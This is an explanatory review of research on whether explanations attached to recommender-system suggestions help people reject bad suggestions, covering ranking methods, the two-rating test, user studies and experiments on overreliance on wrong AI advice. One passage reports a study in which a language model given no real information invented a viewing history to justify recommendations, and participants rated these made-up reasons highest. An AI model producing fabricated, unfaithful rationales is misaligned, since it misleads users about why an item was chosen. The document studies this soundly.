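# Do explanations help people choose better when a recommender system is wrong?

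## What a recommendation, an explanation and a mistake are

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items, such as films, products or posts, for a particular user. Online shops, streaming services and social media platforms rely on them because their catalogues are too large for anyone to look through. A third of all discoveries on the music service Spotify come through personalised recommendations, according to *Discovery Mode*, a Spotify page for musicians.

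Many platforms also attach an explanation, meaning any reason or item description that accounts for the suggestion or helps the user judge it. It may be a three- or four-word label or a whole paragraph. Recommender systems make mistakes, and the user usually makes the final choice. A good explanation should therefore help people reject bad suggestions and accept good ones, but an explanation might just make every suggestion look better.

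### How a recommender system picks items

One family of methods, collaborative filtering, works from the behaviour of other users. In their survey *Explainable Recommendation*, Zhang and Chen (2020) trace it to a 1994 news recommender. The system stores each user's ratings as a row of numbers, finds other users with similar rows, and predicts a missing rating by taking a weighted average of the ratings those neighbours gave. Suppose one neighbour gave a film five stars and another gave it three, and the first neighbour's rating counts three times as much because their tastes are closer to the user's. The predicted rating is then (3 × 5 + 1 × 3) / 4, or 4.5 stars. This method uses no information about the film other than its ratings. A variant compares items instead of people. Two cameras count as similar if the same customers tend to rate them alike, and the system suggests cameras similar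 to those the user already rated highly. Amazon used this variant for its product recommendations.

Content-based methods compare an item's features, such as a film's genre and director or a product's price and brand, with a profile of what the user has liked. In practice, platforms mix the approaches. Spotify says the inputs to its recommendations include a listener's own history, other users' behaviour and the characteristics of the content. Someone who listens to a lot of crime audiobooks may get more of them, and someone with a favourite musician may get a podcast that is popular with that musician's other listeners.

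Both families are fairly easy to put into words, but latent factor models, which led the field for many years, are not. These models describe each user and each item by a set of numbers that the system learns from past ratings, and Zhang and Chen point out that the numbers have no intuitive meaning. A platform could truthfully tell the user that the item got a high score, but hardly anyone would find that a helpful reason.

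Social media feeds commonly rank posts by predicted engagement, that is, by what the user will probably do on seeing them. The social network X published the code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reported. According to the documentation from X, a neural network estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, blocking its author and reporting it. The system then computes

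score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

where a like or a repost has a positive weight and a block or a report has a negative one. Instagram's feed works along similar lines. For posts from accounts a person follows, a lightweight model first selects roughly 700 candidates, and the system then scores about 500 of them and puts them in order, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*. One of the predictions behind the order is how likely the first post is to keep the person spending time in the feed. Suggested posts from other accounts go through a separate system, which ranks them by what the user is most likely to be interested in or engage with, as Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* describes.

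A predicted rating estimates how much the user will like an item, while predicted engagement estimates what the user will do with it. The two often agree, but people sometimes read a post to the end and wish they had not read it.

### What users see as an explanation

Several kinds of explanation are common. "People like you liked this" refers to similar users and suits collaborative filtering. "Because you watched X" refers to an item the user already knows. Zhang and Chen consider this kind easier to understand, since users remember what they watched but know nothing about the people they are matched with. A list of features describes the item itself, such as "clear screen, long battery life, high noise" for a phone.

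The fourth kind is a written sentence or paragraph. Older systems filled in a template, for example telling users that they might be interested in a feature on which the product performs well. The template can also end with "performs poorly", so an explanation can also give a reason against an item. Newer systems generate the text. In October 2025 Amazon announced Help Me Decide, which picks one product and explains why it is right for the shopper. It appears after a shopper has looked at several similar items, and it uses large language models to match the shopper's purchase history with product descriptions and reviews, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Launches New AI Shopping Tool in US for the Indecisive* (2025). A shopper who has been buying children's camping gear might read that a certain tent suits a family because it sleeps four and goes up quickly. Spotify uses Llama, Meta's language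 model, to write personalised explanations, according to Meta's *How Spotify is using Llama to create personalized recommendations* (2024). Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha note in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* that the practice is spreading.

Some of these examples describe how the system chose the item, while others describe the item itself so that the user can judge it. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, observe that "to explain" can mean to justify or to make clear through a detailed description. Amazon's "Customers who bought this item also bought" shows how the item was chosen but contains almost no information about the product. "It is a funny comedy" describes the film, and it may help someone decide even if the system picked the film only because similar users liked it.

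Many explanations tell the user about both the recommended item and the system. *Human Decision Making and Recommender Systems* (Jameson, Willemsen and colleagues, 2015) divides a typical explanation into an argument ("this movie stars your favorite actress") and a fidelity claim, that the argument reflects the system's actual reasoning. Platforms rarely state the fidelity claim, but users tend to infer it because the reason appears next to the recommendation. An explanation is faithful if it states the factors that really produced the recommendation. If the fidelity claim is true, the user can learn about the system as well as the film. For example, someone who sees that a favourite actress was the only ground for the suggestion may decide to ignore it. If the claim is false, the user's judgement of the system rests on a false premise, however useful the argument is.

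Faithfulness depends partly on how engineers build the explanation. Some models are simple enough that the explanation can come directly from the calculation. In other cases, a second program produces a plausible reason after an opaque model has produced the recommendation. Zhang and Chen compare this second method to people deciding first and looking for supporting reasons later.

Some explanations contain no argument about the item itself. Jameson and colleagues take two examples from MovieLens, a film site long used for research. One tells the user that the system has predicted correctly for them 80% of the time, which is comparable to an adviser's credentials. The other describes how the system examined 1,000 users, selected the 50 whose ratings correlated most closely with the user's own, and found that 33 of them had rated the film. The user can draw a rough argument from this ("people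 with my tastes have seen it") but cannot redo the calculation, and may not know whether 1,000 users is a lot.

### Seven aims, and why they conflict

Researchers and companies want different things from explanations. Tintarev and Masthoff distinguish seven aims.

| Aim | What a successful explanation achieves |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Users understand how the system works |
| Scrutability | Users can correct the system when it errs |
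| Trust | Users have more confidence in the system |
| Effectiveness | Users make better decisions |
| Persuasiveness | Users try or buy the item |
| Efficiency | Users decide more quickly |
| Satisfaction | Users find the system easier or more enjoyable |

Some of these aims support each other; a system that helps people choose well will probably earn their trust. But several pairs can conflict, and the most important is persuasiveness and effectiveness. An explanation that convinces someone to buy a novel they give up on at page 40 is persuasive but not effective. The two aims call for the same explanation when the user would love the item, but when the user would dislike it, an effective explanation has to reduce their interest and a persuasive one has to raise it. Counting clicks or purchases therefore cannot show whether people are choosing well, so some researchers ask users to rate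 an item from its explanation and again after trying it.

Transparency can lower trust if users see how the system works and think little of it. Efficiency conflicts with effectiveness because every extra feature in the description takes time to read, and a phone screen has room for only a few. Satisfaction is also a poor guide, since people may enjoy an explanation and say it helped without having chosen better. In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*, Nunes and Jannach (2017) cover 217 studies of advice-giving software and note that there is no clear consensus on what makes an explanation good, which is not very surprising given how many aims explanations can have.

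### Three ways a recommendation can be wrong

The simplest mistake is recommending an item that the user will not like. If the users whose tastes are closest to someone's all loved a horror film, a system may recommend it even though that person hates horror. The user's later judgement determines whether the recommendation was a mistake. Jameson and colleagues define a good outcome as one that the chooser is satisfied with in retrospect, after gaining the relevant knowledge and experience.

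A recommendation can also be wrong because a better option was available. A tourist might buy the French dictionary app that a store recommends and find it adequate, although another app at the same price has twice the entries and works offline. The tourist may never find out, so a customer's satisfaction is weak evidence that a recommendation was good. Even an accurate description of the recommended app would not have exposed the problem without a comparison to the other app.

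The remaining kind of mistake is a suggestion that serves the platform's goal instead of the user's. Spotify acknowledges that commercial considerations, such as what content costs it and whether it can make money from that content, may influence recommendations. Under its Discovery Mode program, an artist or label marks a song as a priority, the song becomes more likely to appear in personalised listening sessions, and Spotify takes a commission on the resulting streams. A promoted song is a mistake if the promotion puts it ahead of one the listener would have preferred, but not if it is what the listener wanted. Spotify says that it only recommends songs that listeners will very probably enjoy, and that it takes note when they do not engage.

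A platform can have this incentive without acting in bad faith. *Dance to My Tune!* (Gambato and Sandrini, 2025) presents an economic model of one streaming platform that pays royalties to two competing labels. Listeners either pick music themselves, which takes effort, or let the platform choose background music. The platform gains by favouring whichever label charges lower royalties. Listeners who notice that the mix matches their tastes less well pick more songs themselves, which limits how far the platform can favour that label. A royalty discount like Discovery Mode's makes stronger favouritism worthwhile, so listeners end up picking more of the music themselves. The model assumes that listeners do not anticipate the bias when they play background music, which seems plausible.

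A frank description of the film may be enough to warn off someone who hates horror. Describing a promoted song would do little for a listener who finds it in their playlist, because the relevant fact is about the platform's revenue.

### What it means for an explanation to suit a person

Designers often say that an explanation should suit the human decision-maker. This can mean several things, including that the explanation is easy to read, with short sentences, familiar words and perhaps a chart. It can also mean that the explanation is personalised to the person's tastes, so that it mentions the director to a viewer who cares about directors and the running time to a viewer who has to get up early.

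An explanation can also match the way people reason. Jameson and colleagues distinguish six patterns of everyday choice. People compare attributes, think through consequences, go by past experience, follow other people's example or advice, apply a policy they settled on earlier, or try something and see how it goes. They often combine these patterns. The tourist who compares price and number of entries can use a table of features. A tourist who always buys from the same publisher would get more from a reminder of how the last purchase went, and one who prefers to experiment needs a free trial much more than an explanation.

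Finally, an explanation may suit people because they can check it. A viewer can verify in seconds that a film stars a certain actress, but has nothing to look up when told that the film matches their "unique taste". Checkability is independent of the other qualities, so an explanation can be fluent, personal and well pitched but almost impossible to check.

### The case for explanations in four premises

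The hope that explanations help people choose better depends on a chain of four premises:

1. The reason carries information about whether the suggestion is right.
2. The user attends to it.
3. The user can use it.
4. The user then rejects more wrong suggestions without rejecting as many right ones.

Each is an empirical claim, and researchers have run experiments that bear on all of them. The chain breaks if any one premise fails.

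An explanation helps a user judge whether a suggestion is right only if it appears at different rates with right and wrong suggestions. Suppose that 70% of a system's suggestions are right, and that the system gives a certain reason with 60% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. A user who sees that reason should raise the estimated chance that the suggestion is right from 70% to about 82%, and a user who does not see it should lower the estimate to about 57%. If the reason appears equally often with right and wrong suggestions, the user should not change the estimate. "Because you watched X" may well be true every time it appears without helping the user tell good suggestions from bad ones.

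Users may not pay attention to explanations, because most of these choices are small. Jameson and colleagues say that one mark of a good choice is effort in proportion to the benefit, and few people will study a paragraph before playing a song. Users often do not realise that they are looking at a recommendation, as when a platform reorders a list without telling them.

A user may understand an explanation and still not know enough to apply it. For example, the number of entries in a dictionary is little help to someone who doesn't know how many a traveller needs. People often form their criteria while choosing, so an explanation might have to supply the criterion (say, at least 30,000 entries) along with the fact. The user must also be free to accept part of an argument and reject the rest.

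Users can err by accepting wrong advice, which is called overreliance, or by rejecting right advice, which is called underreliance. *Beyond Explaining Single Item Recommendations* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2022) still listed both among the field's open questions. Suppose that without explanations people follow 80% of right suggestions and 60% of wrong ones. The difference of 20 percentage points measures their discrimination, or how well they tell right suggestions from wrong ones. If explanations raise the figures to 90% and 70%, people accept more suggestions of both kinds, but their discrimination doesn't improve. If the figures become 75% and 35%, discrimination doubles to 40 points, even though people accept fewer suggestions.

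## Explanations that sell an item and explanations that help judge it

To measure discrimination, researchers need to know which suggestions were right. Quiz questions have correct answers, but whether a film was a good suggestion depends on who watches it. Researchers therefore usually treat the user's own later opinion as the correct answer and compare it with what the user expected after seeing only the explanation.

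Bilgic and Mooney (2005) proposed this comparison in *Explaining Recommendations*, a study of book recommendations. They distinguished promotion (getting the user to take an item) from satisfaction (helping the user judge accurately how good the item will be for them). "Informed judgement" is a clearer name for the second, since satisfaction can also mean enjoying the system. They argued that informed judgement benefits a seller more in the long run because it builds trust and attracts users. A short experiment cannot test this prediction about customer loyalty.

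### How the two-rating test works

The procedure is simple:

1. The system picks an item to recommend.
2. The user sees an explanation, often with the title hidden, and rates how much they expect to like the item.
3. The user tries the item or reads about it in detail.
4. The user rates the item again.
5. The researcher subtracts the later rating from the expected one and repeats this over many items and users.

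Hiding the title stops people from rating a famous film on its reputation. The explanation oversold the item if the gap is positive and undersold it if the gap is negative.

Researchers can summarise the gaps in three ways. For n items, where e is the rating from the explanation and a is the rating afterwards:

mean signed gap = Σ(e − a) / n

mean absolute gap = Σ|e − a| / n

correlation = how closely e rises and falls with a, from −1 to 1

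Suppose a viewer watches five films and rates them 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 stars. The table shows what three explanations might have led the viewer to expect.

| | Ratings of the five films | Mean signed gap | Mean absolute gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After watching | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | | | |
| Explanation A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 1.2 | undefined |
| Explanation B | 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 0.97 |
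| Explanation C | 5, 4.5, 4, 3.5, 3 | +1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Explanation A has a signed gap of zero because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out, but it doesn't help the viewer choose which film to watch. Explanation B makes four of the five films seem better than they are but puts the five in nearly the right order. Explanation C has a perfect correlation because consistently inflating or compressing the scale doesn't affect correlation.

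Suppose the viewer watches every film they expect to deserve at least 3 stars, and is glad to have watched those that do. With explanation A or C, they watch all five films, including both bad ones, so their discrimination is zero. With explanation B, they watch all three good films and one of the two bad ones, so their discrimination is 50 percentage points.

The mean absolute gap ranks B first here, but it doesn't show whether an explanation oversells or undersells. An explanation can also score very well on it when the items are all alike. If all five films had deserved 4 stars, an explanation that produced a 4 every time would have had a gap of zero, but that result wouldn't show whether it could help viewers avoid a bad film.

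### The most persuasive format failed the test

Research on explanations for recommendations started with acceptance. In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) showed people film recommendations with 21 styles of explanation and asked how likely they would be to see each film. A histogram of similar users' ratings raised willingness the most. In a second study, they tested whether explanations improved filtering performance, meaning how well people picked out films worth their time and passed over the rest, and found no consistent effect. One null result does not rule out a modest benefit, but it was an early sign that explanations could make people more willing to accept a recommendation without helping them choose better.

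Bilgic and Mooney then used the two-rating test on the neighbour histogram and two other styles of explanation. A keyword explanation listed words from the book's description that matched the user's tastes. An influence explanation listed the books the user had rated earlier that contributed most to the recommendation. The experiment covered 34 people and 53 recommendations, and participants read about each book before giving the second rating.

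People who saw the histogram overestimated books by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and their expected ratings had no relation to their later ratings (correlation −0.02). With the keyword and influence styles, overestimates and underestimates averaged out to 0, and the correlations were 0.34 and 0.23, respectively.

The histogram may have failed because a collaborative filtering system recommends a book when similar users rated it highly. A chart of those users' ratings will therefore look good for nearly every book the system recommends, whether or not the recommendation is right.

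The zero gaps that researchers often cite as this study's success don't by themselves show that the explanations helped people judge the books, since explanation A in the example above also had a signed gap of zero. A correlation of 0.34 means that the expected ratings accounted for about 12% of the variation in the later ones, and 0.23 means about 5%. The sample was small, so by the standard formula the 95% interval around 0.34 runs from roughly 0.08 to 0.56, and the interval around 0.23 includes zero. The true intervals are probably wider, since some participants rated more than one book. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that the histogram oversold the books, but only weak evidence that keywords helped people judge them.

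### Keywords and tag clouds for films

Gedikli, Ge and Jannach repeated the test with films in 2011 (*Understanding recommendations by reading the clouds*). They compared keyword explanations with two kinds of tag cloud. A tag cloud is a block of short labels that other users have attached to a film.

The keyword format gave each word a strength:

strength = (times the word appears in the film's description) × (how much more likely the word is in films the user liked than in films the user disliked)

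If "submarine" appears three times and is four times as likely in films the user liked, its strength is 12. Users saw the 20 strongest words in a table and could click on a word to see which of their rated films contained it. In the plain tag cloud, a label's size showed how many people had applied it. The personalised cloud also coloured features blue if the user would probably like them, red if they would probably dislike them and black otherwise. For one crime film, "Quentin Tarantino" was blue while violence and brutality were red, so the same explanation could give reasons for and against watching.

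The 19 participants first rated at least 15 films and some of the films' tags. A few weeks later they rated recommended films from the explanations alone, with titles hidden and the order shuffled. The researchers threw out any rating where the participant recognised the film. Participants then saw the titles, read about the films on Wikipedia, Amazon and IMDb, and rated them again.

| Study | Explanation | Mean signed gap | Correlation |
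|---|---|---|---|
| Bilgic and Mooney (books) | Neighbour histogram | +0.74 | −0.02 |
| Bilgic and Mooney (books) | Keywords | 0 | 0.34 |
| Bilgic and Mooney (books) | Influence of past ratings | 0 | 0.23 |
| Gedikli and colleagues (films) | Keywords | −0.46 | 0.54 |
| Gedikli and colleagues (films) | Tag cloud | −0.13 | 0.79 |
| Gedikli and colleagues (films) | Personalised tag cloud | −0.08 | 0.83 |

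Keywords had looked unbiased for books, but they made people underrate films by almost half a star. Gedikli and colleagues attributed this to the switch from books to films, though the small samples may also have contributed. Tag clouds did better and were quicker to use. Participants needed about 31 seconds to rate a film from the keyword table, 14 from the plain cloud and 11 from the personalised one. The difference between the two clouds was not statistically significant, so the study provides little evidence about personalisation.

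The improvement looks smaller in the spread of the gaps, which had a standard deviation of about one star for all three formats. If the gaps followed a bell curve, the mean absolute gap would have been about 0.9 stars for keywords and 0.8 for either cloud. The clouds removed most of the average bias and ordered the films much better, but an individual prediction could still easily be off by a star. The results come from 19 people, mostly students at the researchers' university, who each rated about 45 film and explanation pairs.

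Gedikli and colleagues suggest that underselling may be the safer error for a business, because a disappointed customer feels cheated. But underselling also harms users, who skip films they would have enjoyed and usually never learn of the mistake.

In 2014 the same three researchers compared ten types of explanation in another user study. Tag clouds describing the film's content did particularly well on satisfaction and perceived transparency, although they took more mental effort. That fits the idea that users will accept some effort for information about the item, but satisfaction and perceived transparency are still opinions about the explanation.

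### Friends' endorsements

In *Do Social Explanations Work?*, Sharma and Cosley (2013) chose music so that people could try what the system recommended, because reading a web page is a poor substitute for reading the book or watching the film. They recruited 237 students and staff at a university and collected musical artists that each person's Facebook friends had "liked" but the person did not know. Participants saw the artist's name and picture with one of five endorsements, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to check the artist out.

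At least three days later, 175 of them came back and listened to up to ten of these artists, three songs per artist, this time without the endorsements. They then rated how much they liked each artist.

| Endorsement shown | Willingness to try (0–10) | Liking after listening (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| A friend chosen at random | 2.08 | 4.57 |
| Number of friends who like the artist | 2.12 | 4.14 |
| Number of Facebook users who like the artist | 2.36 | 4.86 |
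| A close friend | 2.52 | 4.57 |
| A close friend and the number of friends | 2.71 | 4.63 |

Showing a close friend's name together with a count made participants significantly more willing to try an artist than showing a random friend's name or a count alone. After listening, participants' liking ratings did not differ significantly between the five groups. An artist could only appear in the close-friend groups if a close friend had liked it, so those artists might have suited the participant better, but in this sample a close friend's approval did not detectably predict whether people would like the music.

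Across all the artists, willingness and later liking had a correlation of only 0.17. This figure should be read with care because the two ratings measure different things. Someone may expect to enjoy a band and still not bother to look it up. Liking was higher than willingness in every group, but for the same reason this does not show that the endorsements made the music seem worse than it was. Every group was also given an endorsement, so the experiment cannot show how having one compares with having none.

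The endorsements didn't have much effect either. The typical rating was close to zero whichever endorsement people saw, and Sharma and Cosley call the effect secondary to people's existing inclinations. Some participants used a friend's name as a warning. One had learned to ignore friends' music, and another ruled out an artist at once if the friend had different taste. An endorsement can therefore help someone reject a suggestion if they know how far to trust the friend.

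To separate these influences, Sharma and Cosley modelled the willingness ratings as a mixture:

h(x) = a · f(x) + (1 − a) · g(x)

Here f is the spread of ratings that people's own inclinations would produce, g is the spread due to the endorsement, and a is the weight on people's own inclinations. The fitted weight was 0.74 when people saw only the number of friends and 0.61 when they saw a close friend and the number, so their own inclinations outweighed the endorsement throughout. The model also sorted participants into three groups that seemed more or less open to influence. This sorting is less convincing because it used only the average and spread of each person's ratings. A person who gives many fives may be easily swayed, or may like trying new music.

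### What people can predict without an explanation

None of these experiments measured how well people would have done if they had seen the title but no explanation, as happens on many platforms. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides something close to that baseline. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens asked members on its home page how they thought they would rate films they had not seen. Members made 26,020 guesses, and in 551 cases the same member rated the film at least a day later. This is in effect a two-rating test with no explanation. The later ratings presumably followed a real viewing, though MovieLens does not stream films and cannot confirm it.

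The guesses were good, with the average guess within 0.02 stars of the average later rating. The mean absolute gap was 0.61 stars, and the correlation was 0.69. Films that members expected to give three stars received 3.1 on average, and films they expected to give five stars received 4.5. For comparison, when members rated the same film twice, typically three years apart, the two ratings correlated at 0.86. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor and colleagues, 2022), an earlier analysis of MovieLens data, also found that expectations were right on average and that errors were larger when people reported being less sure.

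The site's predictions were much worse, with a correlation of 0.34 and an average overestimate of 0.51 stars. Most of the 551 films came from the hundred that the site ranked highest for the member. Among these, a member's guesses put two films in the right order 70% of the time, compared with 56% for the site's predictions and 50% for chance. So members could already rank the site's suggestions better than the site could. An explanation that only made them defer to the site's ranking would probably have led to worse choices.

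A better system narrows the difference. Chen and colleagues trained stronger recommenders on up to 33 million ratings, and their accuracy in ordering a member's films was statistically indistinguishable from the member's own. When the researchers predicted later ratings from the member's guess and one of these recommenders together, both got substantial weight, so each held information the other lacked. For example, a viewer knows that they disliked the trailer, while the system has data on how thousands of people with similar histories reacted. An explanation helps if it gives the viewer the system's information without leading them to disregard their own.

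The MovieLens figures are not directly comparable with those for tag clouds, because Gedikli and colleagues hid the titles and took the second rating after people had read about the film. The comparison still sets a higher standard for explanations. An explanation on a real platform usually appears next to a title and a picture, so it is useful only if it improves on what people can already infer from those.

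### What the two-rating test can miss

Reading about an item can make an explanation look more accurate than it is. In the film experiment, the keywords came partly from Amazon reviews and from Amazon and Wikipedia synopses, and participants read Amazon and Wikipedia pages before giving their second rating. Agreement between the two ratings shows that the explanation matched a fuller description, but not that either one matched the experience of watching the film.

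People may also repeat their first rating to be consistent, especially if they give both ratings in the same session. Sharma and Cosley addressed this by making participants wait between ratings. Chen and colleagues had a cleaner test in 238 cases where a member had rated a film at least 30 days earlier, often years earlier, and then told the site they had not seen it. These members' guesses came after their ratings and could not have influenced them, yet the correlation between the two was still 0.67. Consistency therefore doesn't seem to explain why the MovieLens guesses were so accurate.

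A more serious problem is that recommended items are mostly good. The system has already filtered out what it expects the user to hate, so a typical experiment includes few clear mistakes and offers little opportunity to see whether an explanation helps people catch them. The filtering also lowers correlations, because it is harder to rank films that all deserve about four stars than to tell a film the user loves from one they dislike. The same pattern appears in the MovieLens data, where the correlation between guess and later rating was 0.84 for a broad sample of films and 0.64 for films from the member's top hundred, although the broad sample had only 60 ratings.

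Field data have the opposite problem, because people rarely watch what they expect to dislike. MovieLens members later rated 10.2% of the films they expected to give five stars and only 0.6% of those they expected to give one. If an explanation wrongly put someone off a film, there would usually be no second rating to show the error. Chen and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of guesses that seldom led to a rating, and the correlation rose slightly, to 0.75. The correction works only if members who watched a film despite low expectations resemble those who skipped it.

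An experimenter can avoid both problems by choosing the items, including some that the system predicts participants will dislike, and having participants try all of them, whether or not they expect to like them. This is easy with songs but hard with films, which may be why so few researchers have done anything like it.

### Newer studies mostly ask users whether the explanation helped

Large language models have made it easy to produce fluent explanations, and researchers have tested many such explanations since 2025. But most of these tests replace the second rating with a questionnaire. The survey *Display Content, Display Methods and Evaluation Methods of the HCI* (2025) found that most studies measure users' perceptions, with statements such as "This explanation helps me determine how well I will like this ..." *Tell Me the Good Stuff* (2025), a study of 129 people, measured effectiveness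 by whether participants agreed that the information was sufficient to assess the item. Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, likewise relied on 326 participants' own judgments of how effective model-written explanations were.

Other studies measure intention. In an experiment with 759 people, Feng and colleagues found that explanations fitted to the person's context strengthened the intention to watch a film more than generic ones did. The explanations could have helped people judge the film better or promoted it more effectively, and researchers would need ratings from after watching to tell which.

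There is good reason to doubt that users can report how well an explanation helps them spot mistakes. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) showed 216 people film recommendations with explanations written by a language model. In one version, the model received the actual link behind the recommendation, for example that *Dark Water* is a drama, like *Interstellar*, which the user had watched. In another, it received no information about the user's tastes or the system's reasoning, so it made up a viewing history or a favourite genre.

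Of the five versions of the explanation they saw, participants rated the one without any real information highest, at an average of 3.63 out of 5, and the one with only the actual link lowest, at 3.12. Of the six statements they rated, they agreed most that the explanation would help them identify wrong recommendations (3.78 on average across all versions) and least that it convinced them to watch the film.

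Length may explain part of this preference, since participants favoured longer texts and the versions with the actual link averaged about one sentence. Participants were also judging recommendations meant for someone else, and saw only three of that person's recent films. People would probably notice an invented viewing history more easily if it were supposed to be their own.

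## Why people follow wrong advice, and what a written reason adds

Participants in Wardatzky and colleagues' study thought explanations would help them spot wrong recommendations. Much of the evidence on whether explanations do this comes from tasks with a known right answer, most of them outside shopping and streaming. In a typical experiment, a person answers a question, such as whether a student passed a course, after seeing an AI system's advice. Some participants see only the advice, and others also see a reason for it.

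### How reliance turns into accuracy

Let r be the share of right advice that people follow and w the share of wrong advice they follow. The rate of overreliance is w, the rate of underreliance is 1 − r, and discrimination is r − w.

If a question has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer. When the advice is right a share p of the time,

accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

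The formula shows what happens to accuracy in the earlier example, where explanations raised both rates by 10 percentage points.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination | Accuracy if p = 0.7 | Accuracy if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 68% | 56% |
| Advice and reason | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 72% | 54% |

Accuracy rises by 4 points if the advice is right 70% of the time and falls by 2 points if it is right 40% of the time. In both cases, people reject only 30% of the wrong advice, down from 40%.

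If a reason raises the rates of following right and wrong advice by the same amount d, accuracy changes by d × (2p − 1), where p is the share of advice that is right. This change is positive when p is above 0.5, so a reason that only makes people more compliant will look helpful in any test where the advice is usually right. At p = 0.5 the gains and losses cancel, and accuracy depends only on how well people tell right advice from wrong.

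When p = 0.7, someone who follows all the advice scores 70%. People who saw only the advice scored 68%, because they rejected right advice in 14% of all cases and wrong advice in only 12%. With the reason, they rejected both less often, right advice in 7% of cases and wrong advice in 9%, and scored 72%. So a reason can make users more accurate overall even though they catch fewer of the system's mistakes.

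### How these tasks differ from choosing a film

MovieLens members could rank the site's suggestions better than the site could, but someone guessing a stranger's exam result often knows less than the AI system does. Overruling the system is therefore more likely to be sensible when people are choosing a film.

In a two-option task, rejecting the advice leaves only the other answer, but someone who turns down a recommended film still has to find another one, which may be worse. Experimenters also often tell participants after every choice whether they were right, while a viewer doesn't find out whether they would have liked the films they skipped.

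These experiments are therefore better evidence of how a reason changes the way people treat advice than of how many bad films it would lead them to watch. Reasons can also influence choices on recommender systems. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) compared explanations that mentioned sustainability with explanations based only on the user's preferences. People chose a larger share of sustainable items when they saw the sustainability explanations, and their own environmental values did not account for the difference. The study measured persuasion, and a more sustainable choice is not necessarily better or worse for the person who makes it.

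### Wrong advice without a persuasive reason

People follow a lot of wrong advice even when it comes without an explanation. In five experiments in *Algorithm Overdependence*, Banker and Khetani (2019) found that consumers accepted inferior recommendations from an algorithm. They attributed this to a belief that algorithms have greater expertise in the subject. Earlier research had mostly documented the opposite problem: people distrust algorithms that outperform them and follow their own intuition.

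A shopper who knows little about cameras may be right to assume that software with access to thousands of reviews has better information. But that assumption doesn't protect the shopper when the software is wrong.

More recent experiments with chatbots found a stronger version of the same effect. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that the AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants could answer or decline to answer, and some could consult the model first.

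IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* reports that people working alone answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while people with access to the model answered 9.2% correctly. In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the time, and people with it 6%. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. People with the model were 2.5 times as confident, though a third as accurate.

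Declining to answer was often the best choice. In some of the experiments, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they could expect to gain from answering only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. Going by the overall figures, people working alone were right on somewhat under half of the questions they attempted, while people with the model were right on about one in ten. The stakes made participants more cautious but did not remove the effect. It also persisted in a final experiment where the advice appeared automatically next to every question, which is closer to how a shop or streaming service presents suggestions.

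The researchers picked questions that the model would fail, so these figures do not show that access to AI usually makes people less accurate. Participants could not have known how the questions were chosen, and following the model might have helped them on other questions.

Shaw and Nave (2026) tested people with both good and bad advice on reasoning problems. Participants were right 45.8% of the time on their own, 71.0% when the AI system was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty, according to *The Machine Answers, The Human Is Blamed*, a commentary by onepercentrule. If those rates held for any mix of good and bad advice, the AI system would raise overall accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Most commercial systems would easily exceed that rate, but their users would still do worse on the questions the system gets wrong than if they had not consulted it.

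### What a written reason adds

People who already follow much of the wrong advice they get could benefit from a reason that shows where the advice is weak. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people recruited online in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Half judged whether a secondary school student had passed a course, and the other half judged whether a person earned more than a certain income. Each participant saw a table of facts, such as the student's weekly study time, absences and past failures, and a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The predictions were right about two-thirds of the time for students and about three-quarters of the time for incomes.

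A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw a written explanation in one of three styles: neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The researchers kept the styles similar in length and reading difficulty, and the text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, partly to discourage skimming. Each participant made 20 judgements, rated their confidence in each and then learned whether the answer was correct.

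The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.44), but participants who saw the neutral explanation followed the model significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. The persuasive style had a similar but weaker effect, and the extreme style had a still weaker one, perhaps because participants did not find its exaggerated language convincing. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive text would increase reliance and lower accuracy, but the data supported neither prediction.

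To find out why relying more on a fairly good model had not made people more accurate, the researchers looked at its right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations, people followed both kinds more often. The increase for wrong predictions was as large as the increase for right ones, or in some cases larger, so people were no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, and sometimes worse.

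This analysis was exploratory (the researchers had not committed to it before seeing the data), so it is weaker evidence than the main result. It also does not quite explain why accuracy stayed flat. If the model is right 70% of the time, an equal increase in the rates of following right and wrong predictions should raise accuracy a little. For accuracy to stay flat, the rate for wrong predictions would have to rise 7 points for every 3-point rise in the rate for right ones.

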